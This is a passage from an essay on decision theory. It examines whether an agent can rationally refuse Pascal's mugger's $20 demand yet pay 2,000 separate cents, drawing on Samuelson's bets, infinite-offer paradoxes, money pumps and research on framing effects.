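| 2 | 100 | −25 | refuse |
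| 3 | 150 | +56 | accept |
| 100 | 5,000 | about +5,000 | accept |

These are the choices he made, and they maximise expected utility. He refuses one toss because his wealth is at the point where losses begin to hurt. After a few wins he would be well above that point and could comfortably risk another $100. Samuelson conceded in a footnote that a long series might be worth accepting if the single bet became acceptable at higher incomes. Whelan (*Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, 2024) reports that Tversky and Bar-Hillel, and later Nielsen, published counterexamples with this kind of kink.

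Without the kink, Samuelson's conclusion holds up better. Economists usually assume that people become gradually less cautious as they grow richer. In one of Whelan's calculations, such a person needs $401 to accept one of Samuelson's bets but $1,103 to accept eleven, barely more than the $1,100 they might lose. They would need more than $10,000 to cover the worst result of a hundred bets, and with that much money they would also accept a single bet. So this person would never refuse one bet but accept a hundred.

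Samuelson suggested that the colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $1 against $2. That would have divided the original risk, whereas a hundred full-sized bets add new risks. Dividing the mugger's offer doesn't make it safer, because his promises all depend on the same fact rather than on separate coin tosses.

Samuelson's proof also works in reverse. Suppose an agent finds each of the mugger's offers worth accepting whatever other offers it has accepted. Then paying 2,000 cents is better than paying 1,999, which is better than paying 1,998, and so on down to paying nothing, so the agent should also accept the $20 deal. Accepting the parts therefore commits an agent to the whole, provided that each part is worth accepting on top of all the others and not just on its own. The agent with the inverse-square prior that kept a running total found the fourth penny a bad deal after the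 first three, so it can refuse the $20 without contradicting itself.

### Offers that never end

Even this narrower rule fails if there are infinitely many offers. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, imagine that Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden. She wants as much apple as possible, but she wants to stay even more. Satan tells her to think about one piece at a time. One more piece does no harm if she takes only finitely many others, and if she takes infinitely many others, she has to leave anyway and might as well have it. So each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the rest, but if she takes them all, she loses the Garden.

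With a finite number of pieces, some combination would be the best, and it would include every piece that improves it. No combination is the best for Eve, because she can improve any finite helping by adding a piece. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if she has to choose all her pieces at once, she need not take every piece worth taking and should just take a large finite number.

Vann McGee's "An Airtight Dutch Book" (1999) uses bets to create a similar problem for anyone whose utility has no upper limit. Lopez-Wild's *Countable Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the bets, which depend on when a fair coin first lands tails.

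| First tails | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Bet 4 | Bet 5 | Total from all the bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | +£3 | −£4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −£1 |
| Toss 2 | −£1 | +£12 | −£12 | 0 | 0 | −£1 |
| Toss 3 | −£1 | 0 | +£32 | −£32 | 0 | −£1 |
| Toss 4 | −£1 | 0 | 0 | +£80 | −£80 | −£1 |

The series continues in this way for ever, and each bet has an expected gain of £1. The second, for example, gives a 1-in-4 chance of winning £12 and a 1-in-2 chance of losing £4. But anyone who accepts every bet is certain to lose £1, because a loss on the next bet always cancels any win.

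A person who stops after *n* bets has in effect paid £1 for a 1-in-2<sup>*n*</sup> chance of (*n* + 1) × 2<sup>*n*</sup> pounds. After 20 bets, this is roughly a one-in-a-million chance of £22 million. Each further bet halves the chance of winning and slightly more than doubles the prize. An agent that maximises expected value will therefore always want one more bet, and if it never stops, it will get nothing for its £1.

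McGee concluded that for someone with unbounded utility who faces infinitely many bets, "no rational plan of action is available". A cap on utility solves the problem, because once the prize is close to the cap, doubling it no longer makes up for halving the chance. Lopez-Wild also blames the unlimited stakes. The first *n* bets have an expected gain of £*n*, which grows without limit, but the complete series is worth −£1. If the running totals had to stay within a fixed bound, the expected gain on the complete series would be the limit of the expected gains on the first *n* bets, so this kind of trap would be impossible.

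That diagnosis explains McGee's bets well, but not the apple case. Eve has only one apple, so she can want every piece even if her utility has an upper limit. Her problem is a sudden drop in utility at the end of the series. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* describes such cases in general as a series of choices that get better and better but lead to a choice much worse than the level the series was approaching.

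### Binding oneself in advance

Eve's position is harder if Satan offers her the pieces one after another, each faster than the last, so that he finishes within an hour. If she can bind herself in advance, she can decide to take the first million pieces and no more. But if she can't, and is sure that taking or refusing one piece won't affect what she does about the others, Arntzenius and colleagues hold that she is rationally required to take every piece, and so to lose her place in the Garden.

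Arntzenius and colleagues make this easier to accept by replacing Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece. Adviser 37 can't influence the others, so he does best to recommend taking piece 37. The others reason the same way, and Eve is expelled even though nobody has made a mistake. On this view, she suffers because she can't bind herself, not because she is irrational. They also deny that a series of choices can be irrational if each choice in it is rational, because people only ever face one decision at a time.

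If they are right about that, Branwen has to say which of the 2,000 penny payments was the mistake, not just object to the pattern of making them all and refusing to pay $20. Under the inverse-square prior, the mistake begins with the fourth penny, because from then on the agent overlooks what the mugger has already promised.

Binding has to be very reliable to help Eve. The philosopher Jamie Dreier pointed out that if she had even an independent one-in-ten-million chance of giving in to each later piece, she would almost certainly take infinitely many. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, raises a more basic objection. Arntzenius and colleagues assume that it doesn't count against a decision rule if the rule leads to disaster only for people who can't bind themselves. Meacham argues that this assumption has surprising consequences for other debates in decision theory, and that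 we should reject it. A commenter on *Trust in Bayes* similarly complained that Arntzenius and colleagues defend an agent as rational even though someone can exploit it.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, denies that reason could ever require an agent to accept every trade in an endless series if doing so results in a loss. In his example, each trade gives the agent more money, and the agent can keep what it has by refusing the next trade. If it accepts every trade, it has to return everything and pay a little extra. Suppose reason required it to accept them all. At the first trade, the agent would know that accepting leads to a loss and that refusing leaves it as it was, so it should refuse, which contradicts the supposition.

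The proof works for Gustafsson's example because a refusal ends the series. Eve can't end hers this way, because Satan goes on to the second piece even if she refuses the first. If she expects to take the later pieces regardless, refusing the first gains her nothing. So the disagreement with Arntzenius and colleagues arises partly because the arguments concern different cases.

Gustafsson tentatively advises the agent to refuse the first trade. Any later stopping point would be arbitrary, and an agent that planned to stop after a googolplex of trades would see no reason to stop when it got there. The agent could instead give itself a small chance of refusing each trade, which would guarantee that it eventually stopped. But when the random choice came out as a refusal, the agent might be tempted to randomize again.

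### One more small demand

A mugger who always asks for another cent can't quite do what Satan does. An agent with $20 can pay him only 2,000 times, so there is a last demand, and the agent can reason backward from it. If the mugger instead halves his price each time, starting from one cent, he can go on for ever, but the agent will never pay more than two cents in total.

The agent is in more danger if paying also delays the reward. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine a man in Purgatory who accepts one day in Hell in return for two days in Heaven. The next evening, before he has spent either day in Heaven, God offers him two more in return for another day in Hell. Each deal is good, and God keeps his promises, but if the offer is repeated every evening and the man always accepts, he never leaves Hell. Even an honest mugger could put an agent in the same position if he pays only when he has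 finished asking.

The agent can protect itself by deciding beforehand how much it will pay. If each further payment would bring a larger reward, a higher limit would always be better, but that doesn't justify having no limit. An agent that doesn't trust itself to keep to its limit should refuse the first demand, as long as refusing makes the mugger go away. If he will come back even after a refusal, the agent needs a way to stop itself from paying later, such as leaving its wallet at home.

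### Does being exploitable show that one is irrational?

A money pump is a situation in which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson counts this kind of exploitation against an agent only if the agent knows in advance what offers it will face, because even a rational agent can lose to someone who knows more.

In his opening example, a professor in 1955 prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But she prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because it pays so much more. A dean lets her exchange the full professorship for the assistant one, then for the associate one, and then for the full one, and collects a $20 bribe each time. She ends up with her original contract and is $60 poorer. Some of the threshold rules described earlier produce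 circular preferences like hers.

She could avoid this trap by thinking ahead, so Gustafsson gives a version that works on people who do. The dean asks for a single $20 payment before he offers any exchanges. She foresees that if she refuses, she will end up as an associate professor, which she likes less than the full professorship minus $20. So she pays to keep a contract that was already hers. She might try to escape by resolving to refuse every exchange. Gustafsson replies that when the dean offers her the assistant professorship, she will prefer it to the contract she holds, and that having made a resolution is no reason to keep it.

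By this standard, an agent that pays a mugger 2,000 cents has not fallen into a money pump. However bad the bet is, the loss is not certain, because the agent loses $20 if the mugger is a fraud but gains a fortune if he is honest. The bystander who bought all 2,000 promises back for one cent did inflict a certain loss of $19.99, but an agent that knew the bystander was coming would not have paid 2,000 cents for promises it was going to sell for one.

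A guaranteed loss also may not prove anything by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that someone with inconsistent beliefs may never meet a clever bookmaker, and can refuse to bet if she does. If the bookmaker reversed all his bets, the same inconsistency would guarantee her a profit. Hájek adds that a guaranteed loss of a penny is much better than a 99.9% chance of losing a million dollars.

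Armendt has a better account. A Dutch book illustrates the fault of valuing the same thing in two ways at once, which would be a fault even if nobody took advantage of it. The agent that sold its promises to the bystander has this fault, since it gave two different probabilities to the same fact. An agent that keeps a running total doesn't, because it uses a single probability at any one time and lowers it as the promises mount up.

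The agent with the running total refuses the fourth penny because the mugger has already promised $3,000, which makes his next promise harder to believe. It would refuse for the same reason if he had made the first three promises free of charge. Gustafsson argues that it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about having paid for something one could once have had for nothing, because that money is gone. His argument doesn't count against this agent, though it would if the agent refused only because it regretted paying the first three pennies.

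## Whether a label can be a reason to choose differently

Someone might defend the agent that refuses to pay $20 and then pays 2,000 cents by saying that the offers look different and that it is reasonable to respond to how an offer looks. This defence fails if reason requires description invariance, the principle that wording alone should never change a choice. But people often violate this principle, and some psychologists and philosophers think it has exceptions.

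### Why the wording should not matter

Arrow (1981), in *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics*, illustrates the requirement with a shopper's budget. She has $100 to spend, bread costs $2 and wine costs $10. If her income and all the prices double, every number in the description of her budget changes, but she can afford the same baskets of goods. Economists assume that she will buy the same basket as before.

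The reasoning is that a choice should depend on what the agent can get and how much it wants each thing, and that a new description changes neither. Arrow notes that economists similarly assume that investors want the income from a bond or a share and don't care which it comes from.

Tversky and Kahneman rank the principles behind expected utility by how hard they are to give up. The easiest to give up is that an agent should ignore any state of the world in which all its options have the same outcome. Many theorists abandoned it after Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg published examples in which sensible people seem to violate it. A few also abandoned the rule against circular preferences. But the new theories kept invariance and the rule against dominated choices.

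This agreement is only modest evidence for invariance. A theory that represents each gamble as a list of payoffs and probabilities does not record how the gamble is worded, so its author may have assumed invariance for convenience. A better reason to accept the principle is that it rules out so little. Tversky and Kahneman's version covers only descriptions that the person would recognise, on reflection, as the same problem, so someone who can point to a difference that matters to her has not violated it.

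### How people respond to wording

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group could save 200 people for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and 72% preferred the certain rescue. Another group chose between 400 certain deaths and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. Both groups had the same two options, but only 22% of the second group preferred the certain one. Experts seem to be affected too. Arrow reports that in the study of cancer treatments mentioned earlier, 84% of physicians preferred surgery when they read survival rates, and 50% did when they read death rates.

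Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments is closer to the mugging because it divides one gamble into two steps. In one group, 42% of people chose a 25% chance of $30 over a 20% chance of $45. Another group considered a game with a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, where they could have either $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45. They had to choose before the game began. Since 80% of 25% is 20%, both groups faced the same odds and prizes, yet 74% of the group offered the game chose the $30. They apparently pictured themselves in the second stage, where the $30 looked certain.

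This clearly violates description invariance, because dividing the game gave nobody an extra decision to make. The mugger's 2,000 requests do give the agent extra decisions, so they are more like the paired gambles described earlier. In those, most people preferred a sure $240 to a one-in-four chance of $1,000, but took a three-in-four risk of losing $1,000 to avoid a sure loss of $750. Tversky and Kahneman explain that each further dollar of gain or loss matters less to people than the one before. A gain of $240 therefore feels more than a quarter as good as a gain of $1,000, and a loss of $750 feels more than three-quarters as bad as a loss of $1,000. Each choice makes sense given these feelings, but together they make up the dominated pair.

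Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated the experiment in a London laboratory with real gains and losses of up to £10. They told participants the day before that they would receive £22 for coming, so that losing some of it would feel like a loss. They also put the original problem and some new ones to a representative sample of Americans, using imaginary money.

| Experiment | Dominated pair chosen in separate decisions | Dominated pair chosen from combined results |
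|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, imaginary money | 73% | 0% |
| Rabin and Weizsäcker, laboratory, real money | 28% | 0% |
| Their survey, original problem | 66% | 6% |
| Their survey, problem with an average loss of $75 | 40% | 3% |
| Their survey, problem with an average loss of $50 | 50% | 29% |

The low figure for real money, 28%, doesn't show that people think harder when they have to pay. When the London participants were offered the same small sums without real payments, 34% chose the dominated pair, which is not significantly different. The figure rose to 54% when the imaginary sums were a hundred times larger. In Tversky and Kahneman's own version with small real payments, 60% chose the dominated pair.

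In the last row, the better pair offered an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning $100, and the worse pair offered an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning nothing. Even when people were shown these combined results, 29% chose the worse pair. Separate evaluation can't be the reason, and Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation.

From the survey they estimate that people make about 89% of such decisions separately, assuming that everyone has the same attitude to risk and differs only in whether they judge decisions separately or jointly. That assumption is strong, but the broad conclusion holds without it. Two groups in the survey faced the same possible combinations of choices, arranged differently on the screen. However much people's tastes varied, joint evaluation by people who prefer more money to less could explain at most 33% of what those groups chose. Skill at mathematics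 made no significant difference to how people judged the decisions.

These experiments can show that someone fails to judge decisions jointly, but they can't confirm that the person judges them separately, since there are other ways to go wrong. We also learn little from them about people who avoid the dominated pair. In *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, Ellis and Freeman designed a test that avoids both problems. They divided each decision into parts, paid people according to the total, and reused some parts across decisions. Someone who judges the parts separately should choose the same thing in a given part whatever accompanies it, while someone who judges them jointly should choose consistently among the totals however they are divided.

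Ellis and Freeman ran three experiments of this kind. People invested money in risky assets in one, and divided money between two strangers in another. In the third, they shopped for fictitious goods whose combined values were set by the experimenters, so tastes could not affect the result. The 2024 published version of *Revealing Choice Bracketing* reports that in each experiment, 40–43% of people made choices consistent with separate evaluation, and 0–16% made choices consistent with joint evaluation. Many people fitted neither pattern exactly. After adjusting for how easily each pattern could fit by chance, Ellis and Freeman found that separate evaluation best described 74% of people, joint evaluation 13%, and something in between 6%. The small share in between suggests that most people who evaluate separately use a simple shortcut rather than giving the total less weight.

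Splitting can also make people more cautious. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* cites an experiment by Gneezy and Potters in which people invested less in a risky asset when they decided one period at a time than when they had to commit to three periods at once. Like Samuelson's colleague, they were more willing to take the risks together than one at a time, whereas the mugger's victim has the opposite preference.

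### What common behaviour says about the norm

A rule can be correct even if most people break it. Otherwise, the 29% who gave up a free chance of $100 would be some evidence that doing so is sensible. People's choices after they see the totals are more relevant. In the original problem, hardly anyone who saw the totals chose the dominated pair. Tversky and Kahneman also report that people are very surprised to learn what their two reasonable choices add up to, so they seem to accept the rule they broke.

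Tversky and Kahneman compare this with eyesight. A white circle still looks white and round when we see it from an angle in dim light, because our visual system automatically corrects for the conditions. We make no such automatic correction when we choose. On this account, people violate invariance because they don't notice that two problems are the same, not because they think the wording matters.

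The experiments also weaken the intuition that paying a single cent for a remote chance of $1,000 is harmless. If most of us judge offers one at a time out of habit, each cent would seem harmless even if the whole series were a terrible deal. The feeling is therefore poor evidence that the agent should pay the mugger.

The paired gambles tell us less about the agent that Branwen criticises. The people in them knew the odds and went wrong because of how they felt about gains and losses, whereas Branwen's agent values every dollar equally and goes wrong because the odds it assigns depend on the size of the promise. To test whether people share that fault, an experimenter would have to check whether they trust a promise more when it is divided into smaller ones.

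### What the mugger reveals by asking for pennies

A listener can sometimes learn something from the way a speaker puts things. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, therefore argue that responding differently to two logically equivalent descriptions is a mistake only if they are also "information equivalent". This means that the listener can't infer anything relevant to the choice from which description the speaker uses.

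Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) discuss the finding that people rate minced beef more highly when the label says "75% lean" than when it says "25% fat". The usual explanation is that "lean" has pleasant associations. But people may also infer from "75% lean" that most beef is less lean than this, and from "25% fat" that most beef is less fatty. If so, they are using the label sensibly. Mandel (2022), in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, warns that when the descriptions in an experiment are not equivalent, we can't use the results to judge whether people are rational. In the disease problem, for instance, a reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be. People who chose the dominated pair don't have this excuse, since the problem stated every payoff and probability.

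A request for pennies may well be evidence that the mugger is dishonest. An honest mugger has little reason to collect $20 this way, but a swindler who knows about size penalties has a good one. Suppose the agent thinks that half of all swindlers would ask for pennies, but only one in 20 honest muggers would. When it hears the request, it should divide the odds that the mugger is honest by ten. It should then trust the split offer less than the whole one, whereas Branwen's agent trusts it more.

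To defend that agent, we would have to argue that asking for pennies is a sign of honesty. Even a weak sign would sometimes be enough. Either offer breaks even at a 1 in 100,000 chance of honesty. If the agent puts the chance at 1 in 150,000 after a demand for $20 and at 1 in 75,000 after a request for pennies, it can consistently refuse the first and accept the second.

But the agent with the inverse-square prior needs much stronger evidence. It gives the large promise a 1-in-40-billion chance and each small one a 1-in-10,000 chance, which is 4 million times higher. If honest muggers used the two forms equally often, swindlers would have to demand the full $20 about 4 million times as often as they asked for pennies to justify that gap. Even if they did at first, they would switch to pennies once they learned that asking for pennies earned them more trust.

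The agent can also separate the wording from the information by dividing the sum itself. After hearing a demand for $20, it can think of the price as 2,000 cents and the reward as 2,000 lots of $1,000. The mugger has said nothing more, so the agent has learned nothing new about him. If it now trusts him more, that can only be because the description changed, and Sher and McKenzie's argument does not justify the extra trust.

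### Preferring one thing under two descriptions

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further, arguing that a rational person's preference between two options can reverse when they are described differently, even if the person knows they are the same options. Dohrn (2024), in *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?*, discusses Bermúdez's example of Macbeth. Macbeth would rather do his duty to Duncan than murder the king, but would also rather take the throne bravely than abandon his resolution. He knows that he must murder the king to take the throne.

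Bermúdez requires the descriptions to be consistent with each other and free of false beliefs. Within those limits, he thinks conflicting preferences can be the right response to a complicated situation, because each description brings out reasons that the other hides. Some of these reasons lose their force when a person tries to consider the options neutrally, so there may be no neutral preference that takes account of them all.

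He also applies the idea to two people whose car is stuck in the snow. When they ask what is best for themselves, each prefers to sit still while the other digs, but when they think as a team, each prefers that they both dig. Being able to see the problem in both ways might help them cooperate.

Fisher (2022), in *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality*, replies that the people in Bermúdez's examples know that the descriptions refer to the same outcome. This makes it hard to maintain that they have preferences only about the outcome under a particular description. Dohrn reports Francesco Guala's related reply that Macbeth has conflicting desires and must still resolve them to form a preference.

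Dohrn's own objection is that preferences are supposed to guide action. Whatever Macbeth does, he prefers something else under one of the descriptions. Bermúdez himself says that circular preferences are irrational for this reason, since a person who has them can never do what she prefers most. Dohrn gives the example of Jean Valjean, the hero of Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, who must decide whether to give himself up to save a man about to be punished for Valjean's offences. If he does, the town that depends on him will suffer. Valjean spends a night considering the choice under one description after another. That is a reasonable way to discover what is at stake, but in the morning he needs a preference he can act on.

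This seems right, because it lets a description help people think without settling the choice. The charity appeals described earlier can work the same way. A donor might notice that she could easily spare $1 a day, and also that she could do something else worthwhile with $350 a year. Both are good points, and she should consider them whichever appeal she receives.

Bermúdez's argument would not help the agent in the mugging even if it succeeded. Macbeth's descriptions bring out different things he values, such as loyalty and courage. The agent values only money, and the description changes how likely it thinks the mugger is to be honest. If a single fact determines whether the mugger keeps all the promises, that estimate should not depend on whether the agent is thinking about dollars or cents. A human victim might have other motives, and might enjoy giving a beggar a penny but hate to lose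 $20 to a swindler. She would then be paying partly for the pleasure of giving, so the offers would differ in more than their labels.

### When neither option is better

Sher and McKenzie, in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, agree with Bermúdez that wording can sometimes affect a choice without anyone being irrational, and they offer what they consider a firmer basis for this view. Description invariance assumes that an agent's preferences are complete, so that for any two options the agent prefers one or values them exactly equally, but real preferences have gaps. Someone may think that a mug is worth between $5 and $10 without having an exact figure in mind. If she buys it for $7 after one description and declines it at that price after another, neither choice is worse than the alternative.

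Gaps in preferences can also arise when values conflict. Sher and McKenzie's example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who has to choose between looking after his mother and fighting the Nazis. He may have no higher principle that ranks his duties as a son against his duties as a citizen. Describing Bermúdez's cases as gaps is more cautious, because it says that neither option is better, whereas Bermúdez says that each is preferred to the other. Sher and McKenzie also hold that an agent must never choose an option that is definitely worse than another, so gaps in preferences can't justify choosing the dominated pair.

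An agent could have a similar gap in its opinion of the mugger. Suppose it can say only that the chance he is honest is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10,000. The promised $2,000,000 is then worth between 20 cents and $200, and each promised $1,000 is worth between a hundredth of a cent and 10 cents. The $20 price of the whole offer and the one-cent price of each part both fall within these ranges, so neither paying nor refusing is definitely better in either case. The agent may refuse the whole offer and accept the parts, and the wording may decide its choice.

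This is the best defence of the penny payments, but it doesn't apply to the agent that Branwen criticises. That agent has exact probabilities, and it calculates that the $20 offer is definitely bad and each penny offer definitely good, although the penny offers together are the same gamble as the $20 offer.

The agent with the gap can also lose money when it makes more than one decision. Suppose it pays 2,000 cents for the promises and then sells them all to a bystander for $1. Each decision is permissible on its own, since both prices lie between 20 cents and $200, but together they guarantee the agent a $19 loss. Sher and McKenzie acknowledge that repeated choices raise further problems. To avoid such losses, the agent has to consider what it has already paid when it decides whether to sell.

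The gap also doesn't protect the agent from escalation. If the range of probabilities stays the same while the mugger raises his promise above $200 million, the reward is worth more than $20 even at the lowest probability in the range, and the agent has to pay.
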